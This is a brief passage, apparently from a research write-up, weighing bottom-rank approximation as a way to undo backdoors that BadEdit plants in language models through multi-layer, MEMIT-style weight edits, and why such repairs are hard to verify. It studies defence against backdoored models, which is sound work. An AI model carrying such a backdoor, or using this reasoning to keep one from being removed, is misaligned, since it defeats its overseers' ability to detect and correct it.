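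Bottom-rank approximation is more promising because it doesn't require knowing the trigger. But BadEdit spreads its changes over several layers, as MEMIT does, and MEMIT edits are harder to reverse this way than ROME edits. Deciding how many pieces to remove would also be harder than it is for a suspect fact, because a backdoored model's answers look normal before and after a successful repair.
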